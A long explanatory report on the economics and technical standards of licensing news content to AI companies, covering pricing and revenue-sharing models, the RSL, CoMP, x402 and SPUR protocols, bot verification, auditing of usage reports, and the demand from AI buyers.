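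Other rules are also defensible. *Compensation Design* cites work by Harris, Prasad and Trockman on the least core, which is designed to keep groups of sources from receiving less than they could have earned by themselves. Before the radio station's report, the newspaper and one directory could have produced the whole 12-cent answer, yet the Shapley value gives those two only 10 cents. The least core would give all 12 cents to the newspaper and nothing to the directories, which get a third of the money under the Shapley value.

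Publishers can limit their dependence on such calculations by setting a price floor, the least they will accept for a use. Microsoft may also intend to use floors to let publishers set prices while it measures value. But a floor protects the newspaper only if the buyer can't get the same information elsewhere. If the newspaper asks for at least 5 cents and the radio station asks for 1 cent, an AI company can use the radio station's report to answer instead.

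Without a minimum price, the buyer can decide both what content is worth and whether to explain the sum. For example, Google's pilot shows publishers a monthly total but not how it was calculated, according to *Google rolls out pay-per-value AI licensing program to publishers* (Davies and Guaglione, 2026).

### What the comparison with music gets right and wrong

Bannister compares pay per value to the royalties that ASCAP and its rival BMI collect, which is useful in some ways. A radio station pays one fee for millions of songs, and their owners share it according to use, as with the Internet Licensing Collective. ASCAP also gives more credit for a featured song than for background music in a television programme, much as displaying an article counts for more than checking a fact under the collective's rules.

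However, a radio station knows which songs it has played. Sag argues that an equivalent organisation for AI training would fail because nobody can reliably trace which works influenced a model's output. He expects it would pay almost nobody except the large owners that already have deals. Tracing is easier in grounding, because the software can record which pages it gave to the model, even if it cannot measure exactly how much each one mattered.

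Songs are also harder to replace, since someone who asks for a particular song will rarely accept another but will take a football score from any site.

Music licensing also has legal backing that AI licensing lacks. If ASCAP and a radio station cannot agree on a fee, they can ask a federal court to set a reasonable one. No US court or agency has that role for AI companies' use of news, and an AI company can refuse a licence if it believes its copying is fair use.

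A court would struggle to choose a fee anyway. *Market Design for AI* (2026) explains that whoever sets the price of a compulsory licence can use the content's market price if it also sells elsewhere. At present, a court could base the fee on what readers and advertisers pay for journalism. If AI companies became the main customers, that benchmark would disappear. The court would then have to work out both what the AI company should pay and how to divide the money, without knowing for certain how original or lasting each work was.

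### Could publishers get 15% to 35% of AI revenue?

Mather Economics estimated what all publishers together might receive instead of pricing individual articles. Its range was 15% to 35% of AI companies' revenue, or $1.5 billion to $3.5 billion for every $10 billion of revenue. Mather thought this market could overtake US display advertising within three years, according to Guaglione. In April, the organisation now called the Internet Licensing Collective had already described a "$100 billion opportunity" for publishers, Veseling reported. If that is a yearly sum, AI companies would need roughly $290 billion to $670 billion in annual revenue to pay it at Mather's rates.

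Mather's economic model, which starts from OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue, uses scaling laws. These are formulas that predict how much an AI model will improve with more training text and computing power. A common version is

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where L is the model's error, N is its size and D is the amount of training text. Researchers estimate the other letters from experiments. More text makes the last term smaller, so an economist can compare the benefit of more text with the benefit of a larger model, and attribute part of the finished model's value to the text.

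In *How AI Companies Can Pay Fair Rates for the Content They Need*, Weyl and Castro Fernandez propose a method of this kind. Scaling laws would determine how much of a model's value comes from its data. The data mixture, or the proportions of different sources in the training data, would then determine how to divide that value among the sources. If a developer gives journalism more weight than social media comments, for example, journalism is presumably worth more. Developers already produce these figures whenever they train a model, so the method would cost little. But publishers would have to persuade developers to disclose the figures, and developers would have a reason to adjust the mixture if their payments depended on it.

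The formula also helps explain why publishers would find it hard to collect such a large share. If β is 0.3, removing half the text increases the last term by about 23%, but removing one-millionth of it increases the term by only 0.00003%. A developer would therefore barely notice losing one publisher's text, even though publishers may contribute a lot together. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) similarly puts the marginal value of a single work in a huge training collection at close to zero. An AI company has little reason to pay each publisher its share unless publishers negotiate together and can withhold their text if the company won't pay.

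Mather's estimate is also doubtful for other reasons. Scaling laws describe training, whereas Yahoo is paying the collective for content to use in Scout's answers. Training data also includes code, books and forum posts, whose owners would want a share of any payment. And many of OpenAI's and Anthropic's customers pay for help with work such as programming, where today's news is of very little use.

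A price based on a share of revenue also doesn't account for costs. Every leading AI company was "burning enormous amounts of capital" in January, according to The Scholarly Kitchen's *AI Isn't Going to Pay for Content* (2026). Spotify can pay music owners roughly two-thirds of its revenue partly because sending a song to one more listener costs very little. An AI company pays for computing each time it answers a question, so even 15% of revenue could be more than it has left. Mather's range is a reasonable attempt to estimate what training text contributes to a business, but buyers usually pay much less than a product is worth to them if they can get it elsewhere.

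### Is most content replaceable?

AI companies can get much of what a publisher offers elsewhere. *Publishers finally have AI buyers but no say in the price* (Pachal, 2026) discusses an argument from Brian Morrissey, who writes the media newsletter The Rebooting. He suggests that AI companies have shown little interest in paying because most content isn't unique enough. A publisher may have the world's best enchilada recipe, but an AI system needs only one recipe, and if thousands of sites compete to supply it, the price falls towards zero.

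Pachal cites the market for scraped content as counter-evidence. Companies such as Exa, Parallel and Tavily collect web pages and sell access to AI developers, investment firms, advertising agencies and other publishers. One estimate puts this market at about $1 billion, little of which reaches the publishers. If customers spend that much, they do not think web content is worthless.

But those customers are paying largely for convenience. A broker finds the right pages, extracts the text and delivers it in a usable form, whoever wrote it. Exa charges $1 for 1,000 pages of full text, or $0.001 a page, which is also Cloudflare's minimum. A publisher that charges more has to compete with a broker that may have copied the same page for free. So although the scraping business is good evidence of demand for the web as a whole, it does little to show that anyone would pay extra for a particular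 newspaper.

Publishers have a stronger case when their reporting is scarce. Fagan (2026) considers when the loss of valuable content would make AI models worse, and whether voluntary bargaining could prevent that loss. A buyer can similarly ask how much worse its answers would be without a particular source. Losing one of 30 sites with the same football score would make no noticeable difference. But before the radio station's report, an AI company without access to the Ohio newspaper would have given the pregnant woman the wrong answer.

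The newspaper's advantage might last only a few hours, since other sites can repeat the fact without copying the article. If the story took a reporter a week and cost the paper $1,200, the paper would need 240,000 uses at a $5 CPM to recover the cost, far more than a question about one county's maternity ward is likely to attract. An investor in the hospital might pay much more for a single early report.

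But the newspaper's future coverage of the county is harder to replace than any one story. If the paper closed, the radio station might have no report to repeat. An AI company that wants to answer questions about the county needs continuing access to the paper, even in weeks when few people ask. Pachal argues on similar grounds that AI companies should pay for the library of material behind their answers as well as for the pages that appear in them. For a small newspaper, a modest standing fee plus a charge for each use would make more sense than either alone.

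Buyers therefore have more bargaining power over recipes, sports scores and national news that dozens of sites report. Publishers have a better chance of setting their own price for exclusive data, product tests or specialist reporting, if enough people want them or a few customers want them badly. A single price would be too high for recipes and too low for exclusive data.

### A common unit without a common price

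Content marketplaces could standardise the unit they sell without setting a common price, as online advertising has done. Advertisers commonly pay per thousand impressions (CPM), and an industry standard counts a display advertisement as viewable when at least half its pixels are on screen for one second. Sellers still charge very different prices, but buyers can compare offers because they know what each thousand impressions includes.

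AI licensing needs a similar definition of use. If only 15% of retrieved pages appear in answers, a $5 CPM for retrieval costs a buyer about as much as a $33 CPM for pages that appear in answers. A publisher comparing only the prices might choose the second without realising that they were worth about the same. Guaglione reports that the Internet Licensing Collective already distinguishes between retrieval, grounding and display. Other marketplaces could adopt the same categories, even if they weighted them differently.

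Marketplaces would also have to decide how to treat content that influences an answer without being cited. A study of 1.4 million prompts by the search software company Ahrefs found that ChatGPT relied heavily on Reddit for context on topics but rarely cited it, according to Pachal. If marketplaces counted only citations, Reddit would earn little for that use. Counting retrievals would be easier than measuring influence, but buyers would pay for many pages that didn't affect the answer.

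Marketplaces could standardise measurement by recording each retrieval and use in the same way and letting an outside auditor check the records. Prebid's task force is considering RAMP, a proposed protocol that would measure and charge for access in the same way across exchanges. Two publishers were adopting it, but no marketplace had shown interest, according to *What this task force is trying to solve*. Marketplaces would have to change their systems to use RAMP, and their customers could then leave more easily.

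A marketplace could show all prices in the same format, but a book and a news article would still be worth different amounts. *The Economics of AI Training Data* (2025) lists deals with very different terms, including one in which Microsoft paid $5,000 per book for training rights to HarperCollins titles, and another worth $10 million over several years for access to millions of songs. At $5 per thousand uses, the price of one book would buy a million uses of an article.

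Competing publishers that agreed on a price among themselves might also break US antitrust law. Collective licences can be lawful, though. In *Broadcast Music v. CBS* (1979), the Supreme Court refused to treat the music organisations' blanket licences as automatically illegal price-fixing, partly because songwriters could still license their work separately. Members of the Internet Licensing Collective can do the same, so buyers can avoid the collective's price whenever a member is willing to accept less.

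Cloudflare is preparing for prices to remain negotiable. Lara Cohen, one of its vice-presidents, told Pachal about plans for a system that would notify a publisher when a buyer is interested. The publisher could then agree, refuse or propose other terms.

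## Can permissions and payment be standardised?

Publishers can already post their permissions in a standard format, and software can collect payment before it delivers a page. Charging for the use of their content in an AI answer is much harder, because usually only the AI company can see that use. By October 2026, no leading AI developer had committed to reporting it in a common format. An AI company can also ignore a publisher's posted terms.

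Suppose the start-up with the assistant for expectant parents wants to use the Ohio newspaper's hospital story, and nobody at either company has time to negotiate. The newspaper's server has to identify who is making the request. The start-up's software has to check whether it may use the story to train a model, answer questions or only list the page in a search index, as well as what each use costs and how to pay.

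### From robots.txt to a licence

The newspaper's robots.txt file, which asks certain crawlers to stay away, might read:

```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /

User-agent: Googlebot
Allow: /
```

GPTBot is OpenAI's crawler and Googlebot is Google's, so the newspaper is using these lines to tell OpenAI not to crawl the site and Google that it may, but the server does not enforce them. The newspaper also can't use them to set a price. It can allow one use of a page and forbid another only if the AI company runs a separate crawler for each.

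Really Simple Licensing (RSL), the format that gave the Internet Licensing Collective its original name, lets publishers add such terms. The newspaper puts one more line in robots.txt, with the address of a file that contains its licence. The RSL Technical Steering Committee's *Really Simple Licensing (RSL) 1.0 Specification* (2025) has separate terms for training, AI input (which includes grounding), inclusion in an AI system's index, and ordinary search. A publisher can also limit a licence to certain countries or to non-commercial users. The central part of the newspaper's file might read:

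```xml
<license>
  <permits type="usage">ai-input</permits>
  <payment type="use">
    <amount currency="USD">0.005</amount>
  </payment>
</license>
```

This licence permits grounding for half a cent per use, or $5 per thousand uses. It does not cover training, because the newspaper listed only AI input. A second licence in the same file could keep ordinary search free.

If the newspaper left the payment lines out of its file, it would be offering the story for free. Where terms conflict, a prohibition overrides a permission, and a rule for one folder overrides a rule for the whole site, so the newspaper could exclude a folder of agency photographs that it has no right to license. If the newspaper changes a price, a crawler can still rely on the old terms for 30 days after reading them, unless the publisher has set a different period, and many news stories lose most of their value before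 then.

RSL also leaves open what counts as a use. Payment is due each time an article "contributes to an AI-generated output", but the definition gives no way to decide whether the article contributed.

RSL has well-known supporters but little visible use. Its website features Cloudflare, Reddit, People Inc. and Yahoo, among others, but no developer of a leading AI model. Yahoo comes closest, since it buys content for Scout and one of its employees helped edit the specification. IPTC's *RSL — License*, a count by a standards body for the news industry, found the licence line in the robots.txt files of only two of 502 publishers, the German newspaper Bild and the Guardian. The count misses publishers that post their terms elsewhere, such as in the code of each page.

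The IAB Tech Lab's Content Monetization Protocols (CoMP) take a stricter approach, requiring an AI company to have a commercial agreement before its crawler fetches anything. The standards body argues that AI companies have established ways to buy chips and power but not information, according to PPC Land (2026). The newspaper's site would use machine-readable tags to tell bots whether they could crawl it, according to MediaPost's *Tech Lab Proposes Machine-Readable Tag Allowing LLMs To Crawl Content*. A start-up without an agreement would first have to reach one with the newspaper or through a marketplace.

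IAB Tech Lab (2026) released version 1.0 of CoMP on 10 March and invited comments until 9 April, but does not appear to have published a final version. An online tracker's entry, *IAB Tech Lab CoMP*, describes CoMP as not yet settled or widely deployed. No leading AI developer appears to have said publicly that it will use CoMP.

### Proving who is asking

A crawler normally sends a name with each request, but any programmer can use the name "GPTBot", which belongs to OpenAI's crawler. A newspaper might then give a scraper the access it meant for OpenAI, or blame OpenAI for the scraper's visits. The newspaper can check the internet address a request came from, which helps if the crawler's operator has published its addresses.

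A cryptographic signature is harder to fake than a crawler's name. Under a method called Web Bot Auth, a crawler's operator signs each request with a secret key and publishes a matching key that anyone can use to check the signature. A scraper posing as OpenAI's crawler cannot produce a valid signature without OpenAI's secret key.

AWS treats a bot as verified if it signs requests in this way or comes from a documented set of addresses. AWS recognises more than 650 kinds of AI bots and agents, and classes as unverified any that it can identify only by name, behaviour or reputation. The newspaper could sell pages to verified bots and block the others, or charge the two groups different prices.

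It is not clear how many AI companies sign their requests. In its announcement, AWS names GPTBot and crawlers from Anthropic and Perplexity as bots it can recognise, but doesn't say how it verifies each one. A company that wants to buy pages has good reason to sign if signing gets it access. A scraper operator that doesn't intend to pay is better off disguising its bot as an ordinary reader, so AWS also offers puzzles for suspected bots and hidden checks that a visitor is using a real browser.

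Even a valid signature shows only who made the request. The operator could fetch the hospital story for grounding and later add it to a training collection. RSL has an optional protocol that lets a crawler show it holds a licence, which is closer to what the newspaper needs to know, but the newspaper still has to rely on the operator to keep to the licence.

### Paying for one page

x402 is an open protocol that lets software pay for a page as part of requesting it. Its name comes from the 402 code that Cloudflare uses in Pay Per Crawl. In June 2026 Amazon built x402 into CloudFront, the first time one of the largest cloud companies had added this kind of payment to its delivery network, according to The Defiant's *AWS Plugs Coinbase's x402 Into CloudFront*.

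If the newspaper used CloudFront and charged one cent for the hospital story, the sale would go as follows, based on AWS's *How AI traffic monetization works*:

1. The start-up's software requests the story.
2. AWS finds no payment attached and returns a 402 message instead of the page. The message gives the price in USDC, a digital token pegged to the dollar, along with the address of the newspaper's digital wallet and a time limit.
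3. The software signs a payment authorisation with the key to the start-up's own wallet, then sends the request again with the authorisation attached.
4. AWS checks that the authorisation is valid and that the wallet holds enough money, then fetches the story from the newspaper's server.
5. The cryptocurrency company Coinbase settles the payment. AWS then delivers the story with a confirmation.

If the newspaper's server returns an error at step 4, the start-up pays nothing. Each authorisation normally works only once, so someone who intercepts it cannot reuse it to buy another page.

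AWS takes no share of the newspaper's income, but the newspaper pays the usual charges for the security service that runs the process. AWS's announcement does not name any AI company that pays this way.

Rijo reports that Cloudflare offers website owners a free x402 template and updated it in January 2026 so they could charge different prices for different parts of a site. The template is separate from Pay Per Crawl.

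Marketplaces usually settle payments later, as TollBit does each month. A buyer that fetches a million pages would probably prefer one monthly bill to a million small payments, and the two sides can correct mistakes before payment. But the newspaper has to deliver its pages on credit and trust the marketplace to collect, whereas with x402 the start-up pays before it gets the story.

The x402 protocol is therefore better suited to an AI agent that needs one page from a site it may never visit again. The start-up needs only a wallet with money in it, not an account with the newspaper. But the newspaper must accept digital tokens, at least until AWS adds the direct Stripe payments it has promised.

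An immediate payment can cover access to a page but not later uses, unless the price includes a guess at how often the page will be used in answers. To charge for each use, somebody has to count the uses and send a bill afterwards. The two methods can probably be combined, since the RSL specification has an example of x402 with a payment scheme marked "deferred".

### Following an article into the answer

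SPUR (Standards for Publisher Usage Rights) is trying to make those later uses countable. In February 2026, the heads of the BBC, the Financial Times, the Guardian, Sky News and Telegraph Media Group signed the coalition's founding letter, which InPublishing reprinted. The Associated Press joined in July. The New York Times, Agence France-Presse and The Economist followed in October, when SPUR had more than 80 members in over 20 countries, according to The Straits Times' *NYT, Economist among publishers joining coalition to curb unpaid AI use* (2026). The Reuters Institute notes that SPUR does not sell licences itself and that members can still make their own deals.

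Its main product so far is a standard for telemetry, meaning automatic reports from an AI company about what happened to a publisher's content. SPUR released version 1.0 on 2 October, according to Abu-Fadel (2026), in *SPUR releases AI content tracking standard, invites tech firms to advisory board*. The reports cover five events:

| Event | What happens to the hospital story | Can the newspaper check it? |
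|---|---|---|
| Retrieved | The AI company's software takes it from the newspaper's site or a stored copy | Only if it came from the site |
| Grounded | The software gives the text to the model | No |
| Cited | The answer refers to the story | Only by asking test questions |
| Presented | The user sees the reference or an excerpt | No |
| Engaged | The user clicks, copies or shares, or tells an AI agent to act | Some clicks, through its visitor statistics |

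These reports would give the newspaper information it cannot get from its own server. An AI company that answered 300 questions from one stored copy would report 300 retrievals, while the newspaper's log might show a single visit. The newspaper could also choose which event to charge for. For example, if the assistant often used its stories without citing them, the newspaper would want to charge for grounding.

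AI companies may not want to send this much detail. The SPUR Coalition's draft *SPUR Content Telemetry Profile* would require a compliant company to report each event separately, in real time, to a destination the publisher chose. SPUR strengthened the privacy protections after its consultation, according to ima.press. But The New York Times, a SPUR member, is in court against OpenAI, which might hesitate to send the newspaper a running record of how ChatGPT uses its articles.

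The companies that plan to adopt the standard are mostly intermediaries. Digiday's *WTF is SPUR’s publisher-run Content Telemetry Framework?* reports that three start-ups, TollBit, Redpine and MonetizationOS, told SPUR they would build it into their products. Microsoft attended a feedback event in London. SPUR has invited Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta to join an advisory board, but none had confirmed by early October. Google said it "frequently" engages with SPUR. The other four did not respond to Digiday.

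Some publishers doubt that they need SPUR. Louis Dreyfus, the chief executive of Le Monde, has signed deals with guaranteed minimum payments from OpenAI, Perplexity and Meta. In June he asked why his company should join a coalition to "be on the passenger seat and pay fees", according to a July newsletter by the media journalist Ulrike Langer. David Buttle, one of the standard's main designers, replied that OpenAI was paying Le Monde to reduce OpenAI's legal risk, and that such deals give publishers an "illusion of control". He added that publishers can sign these deals and also belong to the coalition, as the Guardian and the Financial Times do.

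Dreyfus is right that guaranteed money is worth more than a detailed record of uses nobody pays for. But when Le Monde negotiates its next contract, OpenAI will know how often ChatGPT used the newspaper's articles, and Le Monde may not. Buttle, who was heavily involved in the Financial Times' deal with OpenAI, told Langer that such early agreements weren't built around usage data.

### Who checks the count?

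Publishers can use their own server logs to check charges per fetch, but not charges per use. OpenAttribution, which offers free tracking tools, says that tracking citations and clicks depends on AI companies' cooperation.

SPUR acknowledged the problem in its draft standard. Langer reports that four of the five events had no independent observer, and that the company reporting them would also pay for them. A digital signature on each report would prove who sent it, but not that the report was true or that the company had reported every use.

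Publishers could catch some omissions themselves. The Ohio newspaper could ask the assistant a question that only its hospital story answers and, if the assistant cites the story, check whether the next report includes that citation. It could also compare reported clicks with the visitors who arrived. These tests would probably expose a company that reported almost nothing, but not one that left out a tenth of its uses.

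A small newspaper also has little reason to pay for an audit. Suppose the start-up reports 300 uses of the hospital story in a month, at a $5 CPM, and pays $1.50. If the true figure was 400, the newspaper has lost 50 cents. An auditor who checked a marketplace's records for all its publishers could spread the cost over thousands of articles. The auditor might take a random sample of answers, see which articles the software gave the model, and compare them with the bill.

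Buttle wants publishers to write audit rights into their contracts and expects intermediaries to do much of the checking. He points to online advertising, where fraud fell once independent measurement became routine. The comparison is encouraging, but groundings are harder to check independently. A measurement company can place its own code in an advertisement to see whether it appears on a screen. To count groundings, it would need access to the AI company's internal records, which the company would have to grant voluntarily or under a court order.

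SPUR has set up a technical committee on auditing, whose first meeting was planned for 15 October. The committee will define how publishers can independently confirm AI companies' reports, according to FuzeBox AI (2026), a technology company helping to write the rules. Until those rules exist and AI companies accept them, publishers can use the reports to spot trends, but the reports may not be reliable enough to use as invoices.

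### Do the standards fit together?

Most of these standards can be used together because they deal with different stages of a sale. A small newspaper could link to its RSL licence from robots.txt, name x402 there as its payment method and require usage reports in SPUR's format. The RSL Technical Steering Committee's specification supports all of this. A marketplace could then handle the parts that the newspaper can't manage alone. In February, Digiday similarly described marketplaces as potential "pipes" for rules that SPUR or another group might set.

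RSL and CoMP overlap the most, since both cover the terms for crawling a site. If some publishers choose RSL and others CoMP, AI companies will have to support both or leave out part of the web. Payment methods overlap as well. AWS plans to support the Machine Payments Protocol alongside x402, while Cloudflare runs its own billing for Pay Per Crawl. A marketplace could spare buyers and sellers most of this inconvenience by converting one format into another.

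SPUR faces more serious competition from AI companies' own reports. SPUR's technical lead, Alex Springer, said that Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had each begun to introduce some form of usage reporting. If each company defines its own events, the newspaper will struggle to compare the figures, and the companies will decide what to leave out. The companies also have less reason to adopt SPUR's standard if publishers accept these reports.

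Two companies can also support the same standard and still be unable to trade. RSL's protocols for obtaining licences and identifying licensed crawlers are optional. If the newspaper accepts only x402 payments and the start-up pays only by invoice, the start-up's software can read the licence but cannot buy the story.

A reporting requirement could reduce the newspaper's sales further. Under RSL, a buyer that cannot send the required reports must treat the use as unlicensed. No leading AI developer has committed to SPUR's reports, so a newspaper that insisted on them could not, for now, sell to those companies through its RSL licence. Without the requirement, it would have to trust each buyer's own figures.

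Publishers have a better chance of winning this argument together, since an AI company would find it hard to refuse a condition set by the BBC, the Associated Press and The New York Times. But publishers' alliances have a poor record. Alessandro De Zanche, a former News UK executive, told Digiday that their advertising alliances had become one sales channel among dozens. He thinks SPUR is different because it concerns permission rather than price. But SPUR's members can still sign their own deals, and any of them could drop the reporting requirement for a large enough fee.

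### What if an AI company ignores the terms?

To comply with the RSL specification, a crawler must read the licence before it fetches a page. If it ignores the licence, the newspaper has to show that the crawler's operator broke a contract or infringed copyright. Crowell & Moring's *How Really Simple Licensing May Change Online Content Licensing* suggests that AI companies might use RSL to license training material without the risk of relying on unsettled law. They would have less reason to do so if Judge Stein decided that they needed no permission. In the meantime, a posted licence could help the newspaper in court, because the AI company would find it harder to argue that it couldn't have known the terms.

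Blocking has a more immediate effect, because a recognised crawler that refuses to pay through x402 doesn't get the page. But its operator may be able to get the same story through a scraping service, which Springer said can be quicker than negotiating a licence. Some SPUR members are trying to scrape their own sites to find out which defences work, and plan to publish a version of the results.

*Controlling the Machines* (Sweeting, 2026) describes how Hollywood studios controlled the licences for DVD copy protection. Manufacturers had to sign a licence if they wanted their players to show Hollywood films, so the studios could influence how the players were designed. News publishers have no such hold over AI companies, because an ordinary web page has to open in any reader's browser. They could get closer to it with paywalled articles and archives by encrypting them and unlocking them only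 for licensed buyers, as RSL's optional encryption protocol allows, but the free hospital story would remain easy to copy.

A marketplace operator could require every buyer to sign a contract accepting audits and usage reports before buying anything, and could suspend buyers that broke the rules. A newspaper can't impose that penalty with a file on its website. But suspension would only matter to AI companies that wanted to stay in the marketplace.

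Buttle thinks a US court could change this quickly by ruling against unlicensed retrieval, which he said would be "likely to force a licensing market into existence". Publishers are also asking governments for help. *Seven publisher groups ask EU, Canada to act on AI search summaries* (Rijo, 2026) reports that in October the groups asked European Union and Canadian leaders to promise, in a declaration at their Montreal summit, to monitor how AI companies use news. Even if the leaders agreed, compelling an AI company to report its use of a newspaper's articles would require new laws.

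## Will enough AI companies pay?

Too few AI companies pay through content marketplaces to give most publishers a meaningful income. By early December 2026, only four were publicly known to be buying, and OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic were not among them. Demand is most likely to grow among smaller AI search products and businesses that use news in their own work. The largest developers can negotiate directly or scrape what they want, and Google can use pages it already collects for its search engine.

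### Who is buying

| Buyer | Where it buys | How it pays |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, for Copilot | Its own marketplace | Per use |
| Yahoo, for Scout | Microsoft's marketplace | A CPM |
| Yahoo, for Scout | Internet Licensing Collective | One fee that depends on revenue |
| Ceramic.ai | Cloudflare | Per query |
| You.com | Cloudflare | By a different method from Ceramic.ai |
| Banks and other businesses | Factiva | Terms not public |

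The list may be incomplete, since an AI company can pay TollBit's tolls without announcing it. But Microsoft and Yahoo are weak evidence of demand, because Microsoft runs the marketplace where it buys and Yahoo built Scout with Microsoft's technology. Ceramic.ai and You.com are better evidence, although both have far fewer users than ChatGPT.

OpenAI, Meta, Amazon and Perplexity pay some publishers through direct deals. Anthropic agreed to a $1.5 billion settlement over pirated books, and Google has begun paying publishers through its own schemes. None of these six companies appears to have bought anything through a content marketplace.

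A company with a popular chatbot has good reason to prefer a flat fee. At a $5 CPM, a chatbot that used licensed articles a billion times a month would cost its owner $60 million a year, and the bill would rise with every new user. The owner can also afford the lawyers needed for a direct deal, so a marketplace saves it less than it would save a start-up.

Even if OpenAI joined a marketplace, small newspapers might earn very little. In February, Digiday's *Media Briefing* said people ask ChatGPT 1 million questions about local news a week, but didn't explain where the figure came from. If each answer used one article at $5 per thousand uses, OpenAI would owe $260,000 a year, split among all the local newspapers involved. The Ohio newspaper therefore needs both more buyers and a much higher rate.

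### Does licensed content improve answers?

Microsoft's main argument to potential buyers is that good journalism makes AI products better. Nikhil Kolar told Digiday that Microsoft had seen "a marked improvement" when its AI had access to premium content. He named session success, clicks and citations as measures, but gave no figures and did not explain how Microsoft decides that a session has succeeded. James Smith, who co-founded Human Native, said he had also seen better results among his clients, but he too was in the business of selling licensed content.

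Clicks and citations are poor measures of accuracy. A user may click on a source because the answer was useful or because it looked wrong. Citations may rise because the model has more articles to cite.

Kolar also compared answers written with premium content to answers written without it. But an AI company deciding whether to pay needs to compare licensed and scraped copies of the same articles. The pregnant woman will get the same answer, that the maternity ward closes in March, whether the model's copy of the hospital story came from a marketplace or a scraper. A licence improves the answer only if it provides something the scraper can't get, such as a paywalled article, an old archive or a correction the newspaper made an hour ago.

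An independent test could separate these effects. Researchers would ask one model the same questions without the publishers' articles, with scraped copies, and with a licensed feed. Graders would then check the answers without knowing which source the model had used. If the licensed feed did no better than the scraped copies, publishers would have to rely on legal and commercial reasons for AI companies to pay. The researchers would also need to report results separately for different kinds of questions, because access to the Ohio newspaper has no effect on most answers but a large effect on a few.

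Google has provided some indirect support for Microsoft's argument. In *Google's ongoing commitment to supporting the information ecosystem*, Erickson, the company's head of government affairs, describes a pilot for websites whose content "meaningfully contributes to the freshness and factuality" of AI answers. Google has less to gain than Microsoft from talking up the value of publishers' work, since it would have to pay for more of that work. But it was under pressure from regulators to show that it treated publishers fairly, and Erickson gave no measurements either.

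### Legal risk, crawling costs and business customers

AI companies may also buy licences to avoid lawsuits. Digiday suggested in February that if the industry agreed on what counts as properly cleared content, marketplaces would become a safer place to get it.

Suppose the start-up with the assistant for expectant parents copies 1,000 newspaper articles and uses them a million times in a year. At a $5 CPM, licences would cost $5,000. If the newspapers had registered the articles in time and a court found that the start-up had infringed copyright in all 1,000, the start-up would owe $750,000 at the usual minimum of $750 a work. Even ignoring its lawyers' fees, the licences would be worth buying if the start-up thought it had more than a 0.7% chance of losing such a case.

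The calculation is less favourable to small publishers. The Ohio newspaper has no lawyer and is unlikely to sue over a few articles. A start-up could buy licences from the publishers most likely to sue, or avoid their sites, and keep scraping everyone else's.

Legal uncertainty may discourage AI companies from buying content for training. Pachal argues that nobody wants to build a system for buying something that a court might declare free within months. He expects more demand for content used in answers, where AI companies' legal position is less secure. The Justice Department supported OpenAI on training but accepted that an output that reconstructs a copyrighted work may not be transformative.

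Licensed access could also be cheaper than crawling. An AI company that scrapes has to find the right pages, get past the site's defences, strip out menus and advertisements, and return to check for changes. A marketplace could deliver clean text instead. Digiday calls crawling "woefully inefficient" and notes that Cloudflare, which sells an alternative, has emphasised this.

But an AI company can already pay a broker such as Exa to do this work for $0.001 a page. If the start-up used the same page in 50 answers, Exa would charge a tenth of a cent, while a marketplace with a $5 CPM would charge 25 cents. Saving a tenth of a cent on crawling might persuade a buyer to pay a low price per page, but not a price per use that would support a newsroom.

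Business customers such as Factiva's are more promising, because a false report can cost a bank far more than a licence. Digiday lists the data company Snowflake as another marketplace aimed at businesses. Some businesses already pay the scraping brokers for web content and might move that budget to a licensed seller. However, business customers mostly want financial, legal or industry news, and have no use for local coverage such as the Ohio newspaper's restaurant reviews.

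### How much do AI companies take for free?

Most of the figures on scraping come from companies that sell protection against it. TollBit had tracked about 40 AI scraping services by February 2026, according to Digiday, and presumably found them among the bots that visit its customers' websites. An AI company therefore seems to have plenty of suppliers, but it's unclear from the count how many pages they take or who pays them.

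TollBit sent AI bots to its paywall 2.6 billion times in the first half of 2026. This more recent count measures activity better, but it would rise if more websites joined TollBit, even if each bot behaved as before. TollBit also benefits from alarming figures because it makes its money by helping publishers charge bots.

DataDome, which also sells bot protection, reported in September 2026 that traffic from "bad" bots had grown 124% in a year and scraping had grown 185%. Pachal writes that bad bot traffic grew more than nine times as fast as human traffic, which would put human growth below 14%. DataDome has an interest in calling bots bad, and growth rates don't show how much scraping there was at the start. Some scraping has nothing to do with AI, such as shops collecting one another's prices. The increase is plausible, but the figures can't show how many sales publishers lost.

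The estimate that resold web content is a $1 billion market is harder to assess. Pachal took it from a report by Matthew Scott Goldstein, which cited an estimate, and Pachal does not explain how that estimate was made. It is also unclear whether the sum covers one year. The brokers receive this revenue, and publishers can use a large total to argue that they deserve a share.

An unnamed executive at one publisher told Press Gazette that AI companies had ignored his robots.txt file and scraped his site more than 12 million times in three months, according to Brooker (2026), in *Google accepts need for ‘new value exchange’ with publishers*. At Cloudflare's minimum of $0.001 a page, he could have charged about $12,000, or $48,000 a year at the same rate of scraping. This might pay for one reporter. He would have earned less in practice, because many scrapers would have gone elsewhere instead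 of paying.

Alan Chapell asked Digiday how far the black market would have to shrink before a licensed marketplace became viable. The answer probably depends on the content, since a paywalled archive competes with fewer free copies than a story anyone can open. Blocking helps, but licensing deals and protective measures had not slowed scraping by February, according to Digiday.

### What Google says it will pay for

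Neil Vogel, the chief executive of People Inc., said in September 2025 that some AI companies, including OpenAI, were "good actors". "The worst guy is Google," he added, saying it refused to pay for content that its competitors were buying (Fortune, 2025). Google has since begun to pay more publishers, but largely on terms it sets.

Before the contribution pilot became public, Roxanne Carter, Google's head of public policy for copyright, told UK lawmakers that Google did not need a licence to train on pages outside paywalls because training was statistical analysis, according to Digiday's *The Rundown*. She said Google was willing to pay for access to material it couldn't freely crawl, such as archives, private datasets and work that owners had withheld from training. Danielle Coffey, who runs the News/Media Alliance, replied that what Google was willing to pay for was irrelevant if the law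 required it to pay for training.

For answers, Google distinguishes "expressive" outputs, which include a brand, link or attribution, from "non-expressive" ones, which don't. In its view, only expressive outputs might be subject to copyright and so might require payment. But copyright protects the wording of the hospital story whether or not an answer names the newspaper, and Google's approach would give it a financial reason to leave the name out. Google was still unwilling to treat AI Overviews as a use of journalism that it should pay for, and Carter didn't say clearly whether publishers could opt out of them and still benefit from search.

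Google's payments elsewhere are broader than this position suggests. Erickson lists three programmes for news:

- Extended News Previews pays more than 5,500 European publications when Google displays their work in Search, including in its AI features.
- Google News Showcase pays more than 2,800 partners in 33 countries.
- The News AI pilot pays more than 200 publications for extra content rights, special delivery methods and experiments with AI features.

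Google already pays for some news that appears in AI search results in Europe, where copyright law gives press publishers a specific right to refuse online uses or demand a fee.

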